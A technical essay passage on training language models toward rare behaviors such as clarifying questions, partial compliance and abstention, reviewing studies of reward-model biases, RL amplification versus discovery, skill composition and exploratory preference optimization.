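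If the rate barely moves, the developer can try a more specific instruction to help locate the problem. The general instruction requires the model to detect that something is missing, while "ask which country the user files in" removes that step. A model that succeeds only with the specific instruction can write the question but does not detect when to ask it. If the specific instruction also fails, the developer can test the component skills separately, as the next section describes.

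An experiment in *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this comparison. Ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, had to turn questions into database queries in conversation with a simulated user. Some questions were ambiguous, such as "List recent courses," where nothing defines "recent". Every model's instructions described ambiguous questions and told it to ask for clarification of them. Before each conversation, the model classified the question.

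The models called about half of the ambiguous questions answerable. In conversations on those questions, they asked for clarification 15% of the time when the prompt included their own wrong label and 80% when it included the correct one. For the two models that classified best, the correct label raised the rate from 3.0% to 59.6% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and from 0.8% to 89.5% (Qwen3.8-Flash).

The general instruction failed mainly because the models did not recognize the ambiguity. They were able to write the question and use the reply. Once the simulated user had answered a relevant question, the accuracy of the models' queries was on average within 3 percentage points of what it was when they were told the intended meaning in advance.

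Su and Cardie describe the opposite pattern, in which models recognize ambiguity but do not act on it. They asked the same ten models to judge whether each question was ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80.3% of the ambiguous questions and GPT-4.1 flagged 75.5%, although these models almost never asked for clarification when answering. GPT-4 was an exception, flagging only 15.0%.

This evidence of recognition is weaker than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4o also called 61.9% of the *unambiguous* questions ambiguous. A fairer measure is the average of the accuracies on ambiguous and unambiguous questions, because a model gains nothing by always giving the same verdict. By this measure, the ten models score between 51% and 62% without retrieved passages, and guessing would score 50%. Some of the disagreement may come from the dataset, since short questions often have a second reading that its annotators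 could have missed. Still, many of these models seem prone to calling almost any question ambiguous when someone raises the possibility.

Rewarding such a model for asking more will probably make it ask unnecessary questions, such as which country the user means when they ask for the boiling point of water. The second test therefore needs complete prompts as well as vague ones, to measure the difference in how often the model asks for clarification.

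The same method works for the other two behaviors. For partial compliance, the instruction would be to help with the acceptable part and say openly what the assistant will not do. For abstention, the instruction would be to admit ignorance when unsure. Its test set should include facts the model knows.

Even after a good result on this test, reinforcement learning may not find the behavior, because the instruction changes the prompt and therefore the distribution that the policy samples from. A policy might ask 80% of the time with the instruction but only once in 100,000 responses without it. The developer can still use the instructed responses as the good examples in the next test.

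### Putting a good response in front of the judge

For the third test, the developer takes perhaps 100 prompts, obtains a good response to each, and pairs it with the policy's usual response. Raters see each pair in random order, without knowing the sources, and choose the better response. The reward model scores both. The developer then counts how often raters choose the good response and how often the reward model scores it higher. If raters prefer the good response but the reward model doesn't score it higher, the fault lies in the reward model. If raters reject it too, the developer should start with the raters' instructions.

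The good response should resemble the policy's own writing in everything except the behavior. Bai and colleagues' reward models misjudged human-written text, and *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five newer reward models systematically favor or penalize the styles of particular language models. If an annotator writes the good response from scratch and it loses, the developer cannot tell whether the behavior or the style caused the loss. It is safer to have the policy write the response under the instruction from the second test and let a person correct it.

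An even cleaner comparison changes only the words being tested. Fein and colleagues tested expressions of uncertainty this way, giving five reward models the same answer twice, once stated directly and once with the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the answer was wrong, all five models preferred the direct version, even though a warning makes a wrong answer less harmful. When the answer was right, adding the warning made the models 22.6% less accurate on average at choosing it over a wrong one.

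A reward model like these would therefore probably score an invented name for the village headmaster higher if it were stated flatly than if it came with a caveat. The experiment tested hedging rather than full abstention, and three of the five models share a training pipeline. But it gives developers a good reason to suspect the reward model when a policy does not output "I don't know" for questions it cannot answer.

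Raters may have a similar bias, but this experiment did not test people. The instructions raters receive probably make a difference. For the NVIDIA dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told annotators that when a question is ambiguous or has no definite answer, they should generally prefer the response that addresses this. They also told annotators that a clarifying question is sometimes the best response. Raters who see only one turn may still undervalue a clarifying question because its benefit comes later. One remedy, covered in a later section, is to judge responses by the turns that follow.

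### Do judges like partial compliance?

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared users' reactions to different kinds of refusal with language models' behavior and reward models' scores. The 480 participants each rated eight responses, giving 3,840 ratings. Each participant saw a neutral question and a motive to adopt for asking it. For example, with the question "How can I check someone's academic achievements?", the participant took the role of either an employer verifying a job candidate or someone trying to get into a university's records.

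Half of the responses complied fully. The others used one of four strategies: direct refusal, refusal with reasons, redirection (declining but offering related information), or "partial compliance". The table shows how each strategy changed ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with full compliance.

| Strategy | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | +1.11 |
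| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | +2.27 |
| Refusal with reasons | −3.08 | −2.68 | +2.31 |
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | +2.85 |

Scores on both positive measures fell less than half as much for partial compliance as for direct refusal, but nine language models used partial compliance less often than the other refusal strategies. Five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as judges, often ranked it lowest among those strategies, and several gave direct refusal the top score when the motive was malicious. Partial compliance therefore appears to be both rare and poorly rated by the judges, which is the hardest combination to train.

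The result does not transfer directly to the dog example, because Zheng and colleagues use "partial compliance" to mean a response that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague and never states that it is withholding anything. A developer who values openness might reasonably want a reward model to give such responses low scores, however much users like them. Redirection is closer to partial compliance as described here because it declines openly, but it offers related material instead of completing an acceptable part of the request. Participants rated it about the same as a refusal with reasons. None of the strategies matches a finished complaint letter with a clear statement that the assistant will not help hurt the dog.

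Participants also preferred full compliance to every kind of refusal, even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive. User satisfaction alone would therefore be a poor measure of this behavior.

The reward models also differed in their rankings. Two ranked full compliance first on openly harmful requests whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. For questions that sounded harmless, most judges favored full or partial compliance when the motive was benign and refusals when it was malicious.

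Other evidence suggests that reward models are biased toward compliance. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model 25 times on different subsets of two datasets of human preferences between chatbot responses. Each comparison was included in 20 runs and left out of the other five, so the researchers could separate memorization from generalization. When only the preferred response complied, fully or partly, the models tended to identify it correctly even if they had not trained on that comparison. They did substantially worse when only the preferred response refused. The researchers conclude that the models generalize readily to compliance but have to memorize refusals.

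The two studies only partly contradict each other, because the analysis does not distinguish partial from full compliance. A reward model with this bias might rank the complaint letter above a blanket refusal and the poison recommendation above both. The training data may explain much of the difference, since refusals are probably unhelpful more often in ordinary chat than in data about harmful requests. A developer cannot infer from either study how a particular reward model will treat partial compliance, so the third test has to use the reward model that will do the scoring.

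### Why the judge has to come first

Adding good responses to the pool without running the third test may not help. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 partially compliant responses and pairs each with a blanket refusal. The raters, who are instructed to avoid harm, choose the refusal 70% of the time.

In DPO, 700 pairs now push the policy away from partial compliance and toward refusal, and 300 push the other way. With a separate reward model, the best-fitting score for partial compliance is about 0.85 (log(0.7/0.3)) below the score for refusal. The reward model had to extrapolate a score for partial compliance before the developer added these responses, but now it has 1,000 comparisons that on balance favor refusal.

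Reinforcement learning then uses this evidence to update the policy. Suppose one response in a group of eight partially complies and scores lower than the other seven, which are refusals with equal scores. GRPO gives the partially compliant response an advantage of about −2.6, however small the score gap. This penalty is as large as the bonus for a rare success in the previous section. As a result, the 1,000 good responses the developer paid for end up training the policy not to produce good responses.

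If the third test shows that the judge is at fault, the developer can rewrite the raters' instructions, collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. Sometimes the developer can instead use a quicker repair, which edits the reward model's internal activations. Fein and colleagues recorded these activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, which they removed from the activations before the model computed its score. This significantly reduced the bias against uncertainty in all five reward models. Afterward, each model tended to score the direct version higher on questions where it could identify the right answer, and the hedged version higher where it could not. The repair did not significantly reduce accuracy on a general benchmark. It worked much less well for flattery and for sensitivity to writing style,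 and they did not try it on partial compliance.

### When annotators reject both responses

Annotators sometimes notice that a pool has no good response, but most preference datasets give them no way to record this. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely allow even a tie, because a tie seems to convey no useful information about the two responses.

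*HelpSteer3-Preference* is an exception. It contains 40,476 comparisons, each between responses from two of 17 models. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". They could also choose "Neither response is valid" if both were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

Wang and colleagues then removed every comparison that had received even one such vote. This makes sense for training a reward model, since the Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent the judgment that both responses are bad. But the removed comparisons contain prompts on which at least one annotator thought two different models had failed, and a developer could give those prompts to people who write demonstrations.

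The filter also removed prompts from reinforcement learning, because Wang and colleagues reused the reward model's training prompts for that stage. The policy therefore got no direct training on some of the requests that models had handled worst.

Keeping the votes would still not reveal every missing behavior, because under the guidelines annotators may use the label only for egregious failures. Of the three running examples, the two invented headmasters would qualify if the annotator could establish that both names are wrong. The two tax dates probably would not, because each correctly answers a natural reading of the question, and the guidelines tell annotators to state a preference when neither response has a critical error. Annotators would not vote on the request about the dog, because they had to skip any task that asked for unsafe content.

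Two checkboxes on the annotation form may be more useful. Annotators could tick one if a response contained an unwarranted refusal, and the other if it failed to address a false premise, mistake or ambiguity in the prompt, but only if the omission made the response confusing or misleading. If annotators tick the same box for both responses, the pool probably lacks the wanted behavior, and the developer can count such cases without collecting new data.

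### Choosing a remedy

A behavior counts as present if it appears often enough to be sampled on a reasonable number of prompts in the planned run, and as preferred if it usually wins the third test. Demonstrations can teach a behavior that the judge ranks low, because supervised fine-tuning does not need a judge. But later preference training with the same judge will tend to remove the behavior, so the judge still needs to be fixed.

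| | The judge prefers the behavior | The judge does not prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| **Present in the samples** | Run preference training as planned, and check that the behavior becomes more common. | Repair the raters' instructions or the reward model, then train on the policy's own samples. |
| **Absent or too rare** | Supply the behavior through wider exploration, demonstrations, added candidates or prompting, then train. | Repair the judge first and repeat the third test. Only then supply the behavior. |

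## When reinforcement learning reaches behaviors the starting model did not show

When a behavior is absent or very rare, a developer can pay people to write examples of it. But ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes produces such behaviors without those examples, and published experiments give some idea of when it will.

Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check thousands of math answers or pieces of code and researchers can count successes before and after training. Clarifying questions and partial compliance have no correct answer to check against, so the results don't apply to them directly.

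### Evidence that training mostly amplifies

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on math, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the math benchmark Minerva, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

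The researchers conclude that RLVR made correct answers more likely on problems the starting model could already solve occasionally, and that the trained model could no longer solve some other problems. Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since a model given hundreds of attempts at a numerical answer will sometimes be right by chance. To check, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The starting model had solved 25 of these, each in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one response contained correct reasoning, so guessing explains little of the result.

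For many developers, amplification is enough. If a policy asks a clarifying question in 1% of the cases that need one, they want to raise that to 90%, whether or not the behavior counts as new. Relying on amplification is a problem only when the behavior is too rare to sample.

An average score can hide changes in which problems a model solves. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore follow individual questions, giving both models the same number of attempts at each. They speak of *preservation* when both models solve a question at least once, *expansion* when only the trained model does, and *shrinkage* when only the starting model does. The 2026 text of the paper gives these counts for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had an unusually long reinforcement learning run:

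| | Trained model solves it | Trained model never solves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting model solves it** | 2,388 (preservation) | 175 (shrinkage) |
| **Starting model never solves it** | 48 (expansion) | 793 |

Each model made at least 1,024 attempts at each question. A question that a model solves about once in a thousand attempts can move between cells by luck, so some of the 48 gains may not be real. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were 3.6 times as many losses as gains.

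That ratio makes expansion look rarer than it was, because the starting model had solved 2,563 questions and missed only 841. After training, the model failed 6.8% of the questions it had solved before and solved 5.7% of those it had missed.

Some apparent gains from training are only changes in formatting. When Wu and colleagues tested the starting model on logic puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection, the checker rejected many of its answers for details such as how it wrote a fraction. ProRL, which was trained on these puzzles, mostly used the expected format. After correcting for this, the researchers found that ProRL still had an advantage on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts they show. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, by contrast, ProRL succeeded on the first attempt 96% of the time and the starting model 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

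Wu and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in two ways on the same math dataset. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model gained at least as many questions as it lost on each of six benchmarks. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it lost more than it gained on four of them. On Minerva, SFT gained 28 questions and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34. DAPO was still better on the first attempt, at 40.8% against 36.0%. SFT has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from written solutions. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training on a stronger model's responses could extend what a model can solve.

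Losses can grow as reinforcement learning continues. In a DAPO run on a smaller model, Wu and colleagues counted 13 questions gained and 22 lost on an olympiad benchmark after 30 steps, and 5 gained and 61 lost after 300 steps. This pattern resembles the coverage collapse that Huang and colleagues proved for an artificial problem, but the counts alone are not enough to establish that the cause is the same.

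Zhou and Li (2026) investigated where in a response the lost solutions disappear in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution and group them by first number and operation. Between steps 50 and 275 of one run, first-attempt success rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

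The late model could still complete many of the missing solutions, but it had mostly stopped starting them. For openings it rarely chose, it produced a valid solution with that opening only 1.8% of the time. When the researchers supplied just the opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", the rate rose to 21.2%. A policy that begins every reply to a sensitive request with "I'm sorry, but" might similarly fail to start replies that it could complete.

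### From no successes to nearly perfect scores

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the strongest counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by their colored tape. They invented a programming syntax for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept any tape containing a given sequence of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of them in 128 attempts each.

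GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress, as expected when every response in a group scores zero. The researchers then rewarded the fraction of test cases that each program passed. Programs improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 1% passing every test. After the researchers switched back to the pass/fail reward, little seemed to change for about 450 steps, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

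The starting model's measured success rate of zero does not rule out that it could solve these puzzles on rare occasions. If the measurement covered all 100 test puzzles, it used 12,800 attempts, and a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would have a 28% chance of showing no success. Each training step drew 768 responses, so 450 steps at that same rate would include about 35 successes. This possibility hardly matters to a developer, because the plain reward failed on this model and the staged reward worked.

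A zero from only eight attempts per problem is much weaker evidence. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct before training, based on 16 attempts at each of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a math competition. The scores imply two correct answers in 480 attempts, each on a different problem. With only eight of those attempts per problem, there would have been a one in four chance of missing both and reporting a pass@8 of zero for the whole competition.

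The Manufactoria experiment succeeded because of partial credit, which gave different scores to programs that all failed. Programs that passed more tests were usually closer to a full solution. Partial credit also helped in Clay and colleagues' movie-quotation experiments, but it isn't always enough. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, Sun and colleagues saw the partial scores rise a little and then level off, and no program passed every test.

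They also tried replacing partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. Practice on a family of puzzles about matching color patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, but practice on an equally difficult family that treated colors as binary digits did not.

Sun and colleagues suggest scoring against a rubric in fields that have no test cases. A rubric for partial compliance would need carefully chosen weights. Suppose a response to the dog request earns one point for drafting the complaint, one for withholding the poison, and one for saying openly that it is withholding it. A blanket refusal scores 2 and full compliance scores 1. If the policy samples only those two kinds of response, training moves it toward refusal, just as the annotators' choices did. If drafting the complaint earned two points instead, both responses would score 2, a letter that silently omits the poison would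 score 3, and a letter that openly refuses to provide it would score 4. Training would then move the policy away from both of its habits, provided that it sampled one of the better responses.

### Combining skills the model already has

A new behavior can be a combination of familiar parts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using invented functions that transform strings of letters. They taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final string.

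Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning taught a model to combine functions when it trained on simple combinations, but not when it trained only on single functions. The model then solved unseen combinations, including some that nested more functions than any in training. The skill also transferred to the Countdown puzzle, as long as the model had already learned that puzzle's basic skills. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the same training problems produced no such generalization.

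In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, however, extra attempts partly closed the gap between the starting model and the trained one on two-function problems, so reinforcement learning probably had some successes to reward. On problems with three or more functions, the gap remained even with many attempts. Most likely, training rewarded the combinations the model could sample and the learned skill then spread to harder ones, which is one way an unsampled response can gain probability.

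*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* controls better for what the model has seen before. It pretrains a model on chains of symbol-rewriting rules, so the whole training distribution is known. After reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, the model solves held-out problems that the pretrained model solves only occasionally, even with far more attempts.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) removed from the training data every Countdown puzzle whose solution used the pattern A/B + C or an extension of it. The starting model could write such expressions, but it almost never used them in puzzles where they were correct, even with 512 times the training budget. After reinforcement learning on other puzzles, it began using them where they were correct. The starting model resembles one that can write a clarifying question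 but fails to do so when one is needed.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much component skills matter for reinforcement learning. Its questions about fictional people required one fact from the model's training and another from the prompt. A model that had practiced both kinds of recall separately improved greatly under reinforcement learning, and its advantage persisted at 512 attempts. Models that had practiced only one kind generalized much less well. But the model with both skills answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions before reinforcement learning, so the experiment supports the need for component skills but doesn't show that reinforcement learning produced a missing behavior.

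Reinforcement learning had less success in *OMEGA* (2025), where trained models often scored above 69% on individual math skills but almost always failed when a problem required two of them together. Training had included only the separate skills, so this agrees with what Yuan and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues, however, trained a model to write bouncing-ball simulations with one complication each, and it then handled several unseen combinations of complications 60% to 70% of the time. They suggest that pieces of code are easier to combine than mathematical strategies.

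The results of *Select and Improve* (2026) conflict more directly with those of Yuan and colleagues, as the paper acknowledges. The model had the component skills for chained algebra problems, but reinforcement learning on the chains achieved nothing unless supervised fine-tuning had first included some two-part examples. This is possibly because the reinforcement learning problems had three to five parts, which would have made a first success harder to reach than on Yuan and colleagues' two-function problems.

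*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on tasks that need the whole combination of skills. The paper reports that this also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills might not be enough for combined tasks. For partial compliance, this would mean training on prompts that mix acceptable and unacceptable requests. Anthropic's early data had separate collections for helpfulness and harmlessness, which looks more like practicing each skill alone.

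### Qu's three regimes

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that these results seem to conflict because the starting models were in different states. Before training, a developer should measure how often the model produces a complete success (Qu's "full-solution support") and how well it performs each component step when given the setup for that step ("primitive coverage"). The weakest step determines the primitive coverage score, since one unreliable step can spoil the whole response.

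In the *amplification* regime, both measurements are high. The model already succeeds sometimes, and reinforcement learning can make it succeed reliably. Most of Yue and colleagues' results fall in this regime.

In the *composition-limited* regime, the model can do every step of a task but almost never combines them in one attempt. Reinforcement learning may work if the model happens to produce a complete success during training. Otherwise the developer has to make a complete success more likely, for example with partial credit, easier problems or a few demonstrations.

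In the *acquisition-limited* regime, the model also lacks at least one of the steps. Qu recommends teaching the missing step first, through further pretraining, SFT or a stronger model's responses.

Qu tested the scheme on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. The test problems required two to four operations in a row and used both kinds. Before reinforcement learning, Qu gave copies of each model different amounts of supervised training. The table shows first-attempt success before and after GRPO, and the "after" figures are averages over three runs.

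| Supervised practice | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| One operation, plus 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, plus 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both operations, plus 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

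The third row is the most important. Before reinforcement learning, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved no test problems in 64 attempts. After it, both Qwen models still solved none, so mastering each operation was not enough. When the models were first given 100 worked examples of combining the operations, the same training succeeded on all three.

Gemma improved without those examples, perhaps because it could already solve a few of the training prompts on rare occasions. Its training logs show that before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each, or roughly one success in 21,000 attempts. The test set allowed only 9,600 attempts, so a behavior that rare would probably not appear. Qu's result is a good reason to count successes on the training prompts as well as on a held-out test.

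The evidence for measuring component skills is weaker. The models in the second row had seen one of the operations only inside combinations. They scored 1% or less when Qu tested that operation alone, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions, so the isolated test missed something they could do. Reinforcement learning improved all three models. Qu concedes that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already does. For now, the component tests are more useful for choosing a remedy than for predicting whether a run will succeed.

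Another test, which Qu calls a handoff curve, measures how often the model finishes correctly when given the first few steps of a good solution. A large improvement over its unaided success rate suggests that the model has trouble starting or choosing steps. Supplying openings, as Zhou and Li did, is a simple version of this.

Qu offers no principled cutoff between high and low support, and any cutoff must depend on how many responses the planned run will draw. The experiments also used tiny models and artificial problems with agreed-upon steps.

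### What carries over to preference training

Online preference training also learns from sampled responses, so it too can reinforce a behavior only after the model has produced it. It also tends to concentrate the model on a few kinds of response, which can do more harm in chat than in math. A math model that loses three of its four routes to a correct answer still gives the user that answer, but a chat model that no longer abstains will make up an answer when it lacks the information, such as a headmaster's name.

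Preference training may even be more prone to amplification, because it usually follows SFT. Qu cites experiments in which reinforcement learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints could raise success both on the first attempt and when many attempts were allowed, while reinforcement learning after SFT mainly concentrated existing behavior.

The reward differs more. A reward model gives graded scores, so two imperfect responses rarely tie. The differences in score could act like Sun and colleagues' partial credit and guide the policy toward a behavior it has never shown, but they could equally guide it away. A program that passes more tests is usually closer to being correct, but a reward model may score a hedged guess below a confident one, even though the hedged guess is closer to abstention.

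Pass@k also needs a stricter definition of success. A chat model will probably ask a clarifying question about almost any prompt if it gets enough attempts, so a high score on vague prompts means little unless the model also answers complete prompts directly.

None of the evidence for discovery applies to DPO on a stored dataset, which samples no new responses.

### Placing the three behaviors

Qu tested only string puzzles, so applying the regimes to the running examples is inference.

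How well reinforcement learning can teach a model to ask clarifying questions probably depends on how obvious the gap in the prompt is. Models already ask fairly often when a prompt plainly lacks something, and reinforcement learning should be able to amplify that. Even the 0.2% rate that Su and Cardie measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo would produce a question in about 160 of 10,000 groups of eight responses. But the models in that study were barely better than chance at judging which questions were ambiguous, so in subtle cases like the tax deadline, they may not recognize the ambiguity. If so, the behavior is acquisition-limited, and more sampling would mostly teach the model to ask more often.

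A model can easily write "I don't know," but it may not be able to distinguish facts it has learned from facts it would invent. A developer can test this by asking the model whether it knows the answer to each of several hundred questions, then checking its actual answers. If the model can tell the difference, training should mainly have to make it abstain more often when it would otherwise invent an answer. If it can't, reinforcement learning may instead teach it a crude rule, such as abstaining on every question about a village school.

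A checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise scores an honest admission of not knowing the same as a wrong name, so RLVR with that checker will not teach abstention, however often the policy samples it.

Partial compliance is the most likely of the three to be composition-limited. Most chat models can write a complaint to a city council, and most can decline to recommend a poison. The developer can confirm this by making the two requests separately, then combine them and count the responses that do both. If the count is near zero, Qu's results suggest that a small set of demonstrations may help far more than a longer run. The developer could also use methods that make the policy explore more widely.

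To find out what those demonstrations need to contain, the developer could supply the first line of the complaint letter and let the policy continue. If the policy finishes the letter and then openly declines the rest of the request, it mainly needs to learn to start by helping. If it goes on to recommend a poison instead, the demonstrations need to show the change from helping to declining.

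## Making the model explore more widely

Before paying for demonstrations, a developer can try to get more from the model's own samples, most simply by drawing more of them. Researchers have also designed training objectives that push the model toward responses it has not yet produced, and some of these methods have proofs about how quickly they learn. The measured benefits are modest, and there is little evidence so far that these methods produce new kinds of behavior.

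### Cheap measures

If one response in a thousand is partially compliant, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 raises the chance of sampling one from 0.8% to 6.2%. The chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of responses, so this is an inefficient way to find very rare behaviors. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a large math training set. The model failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

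The developer should check the limit on response length before drawing more samples. Qu and colleagues warn that a tight limit makes problems look harder than they are, because it cuts off some responses before they reach an answer.

Raising the temperature makes rare tokens more likely. Suppose a single token determines whether a response asks a clarifying question, and the probability of asking is 1% at temperature 1. At temperature 1.5, it is about 4.5%. But the higher temperature applies to every token. If each of 200 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being an error that ruins the response, 82% of responses avoid such errors at temperature 1. At temperature 1.5, the chance of an error rises to about 1% per token, and only 14% of responses avoid them. A developer could limit these errors by raising the temperature for only the first few tokens, which often determine whether the response is a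 refusal.

Bai and colleagues sampled from several versions of their model at once, using snapshots from different points in a training run and from different weekly rounds of data collection. They did this because they had noticed that RLHF narrows the range of a policy's outputs. For example, their trained models were less than a tenth as likely as models without RLHF to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. A narrower policy gives crowdworkers less varied responses to compare, which could make each round less useful than the last.

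They describe this as a partial solution, and their controlled test of online collection did not isolate its effect. Online collection as a whole did yield better responses. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between the original models' responses but on only 67% of those from the online rounds, which suggests that the later responses were harder to tell apart in quality. The lower agreement is evidence of quality rather than variety, since equally good answers of one kind would give the same result.

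Older snapshots are most useful when the policy used to show a behavior and has since lost it. If no version ever showed the behavior, mixing versions will not supply it.

### Optimism about untried responses

These measures leave it to chance which responses get tried, an approach called passive exploration. Active exploration instead steers the policy toward responses whose value is still uncertain. Most active methods treat each option as if it were as good as the evidence allows, a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

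Suppose annotators have judged 1,000 comparisons involving a response that states a tax deadline, and it won half of them. Its true win rate is probably between 47% and 53%. They have judged only four comparisons involving a clarifying question, which won two. Its true win rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The two averages are equal, but an optimistic learner tries the question next, because 93% is higher than 53%. If the question is that good, the learner has found a better response. If it isn't, a few more comparisons will bring the upper limit down and the learner can try other responses.

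When there are only a few options, a learner can add a bonus to each option's score that shrinks as the option is tried more often, typically in proportion to 1/√n after n trials. This doesn't work directly for language models, because they almost never produce the same long response twice.

### How XPO works

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, add optimism to DPO by changing one line of code. Their method, XPO, repeats three steps:

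1. The current policy writes one response to a prompt, and the reference model writes another.
2. A judge chooses the better response, and the pair joins all the earlier pairs.
3. Training adjusts the policy to minimize the following sum:

(DPO loss on all pairs) + α · Σ log π(response from the reference model)

The constant α sets the strength of the bonus. The added term gets smaller when the policy assigns less probability to responses that the reference model generated. Because probabilities sum to 1, the probability these responses lose goes to other responses.

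The bonus can lower the probability of good responses without making the DPO loss worse. Suppose the reference model answers "April 15" 60% of the time and "January 31" almost 40% of the time, and annotators like the two equally. A policy that cuts these probabilities to 30% and 20% fits the comparisons as well as one that keeps them, because the DPO loss depends only on how the two change relative to each other. The bonus makes training favor the policy with the lower probabilities, since it leaves half of its probability for responses that nobody has compared.

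The formula for the ideal policy, derived earlier, shows why this counts as optimism. Rearranged, it gives

β log Z = r(y) − β log( π(y)/π₀(y) )

for every response y. The left side is the highest value of the training objective that any policy can reach. The comparisons largely determine the relative rewards of the reference model's responses. If the policy makes those responses less likely, the right side increases, so the policy now fits a world where a higher value is possible. That can be true only if some other response earns more reward. In the next round the policy samples other responses, and the judge's choices show whether any of them does.

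The displaced probability might go to a clarifying question, but it might also go to gibberish or to a recommendation for dog poison. Offline DPO can also displace probability without controlling where it goes. For example, training on pairs of refusals made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse less often. Unlike offline DPO, XPO has a judge evaluate the new responses.

### What the theorem guarantees

Xie and colleagues first show that online DPO can be very slow without an exploration bonus. In their example, there are only two possible responses, and the reference model rarely gives the better one. With constant probability, every policy DPO produces in about the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds stays well below the optimum. That is about 134,000 rounds when β = 0.01 but only six when β = 0.05, so the result matters mainly when β, which sets the penalty for leaving the reference model, is small.

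Under the earlier formula for the ideal policy, a response that scores R points above the alternatives can dominate that policy even if it starts out nearly exp(R/β) times less likely than they are. Passive sampling may need about that many draws to find it, so the number of samples required can grow exponentially with the reward range.

For XPO, the theorem says that after T rounds the best policy found falls short of the optimum by at most about

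(V + R) · exp(2R) · √(C · log N / T)

up to constants and some logarithmic factors. R is now the full range of the rewards, V limits how far a policy may depart from the reference model, and N is the number of policies under consideration. C is the coverability, which measures how well the *best possible* sampling distribution would cover the responses of all these policies. The coverage coefficient, by contrast, measures how well the reference model covers them. In the problem with two responses, a coin flip covers both, so C is at most 2 even if the reference model gives the better response one time in a million.

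The guarantee requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the ideal policy be among those considered, and that each round solve the optimization problem exactly. Xie and colleagues expect the optimization to become harder as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most. XPO can need few samples without contradicting the coverage lower bound that Foster and colleagues proved, because it does the search as part of solving the optimization problem.

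Coverability may also be enormous for language, because its only general upper limit is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length. The theorem is useful only if the policies under consideration have enough in common to make the true value far smaller.

### Why one-sided comparisons teach little

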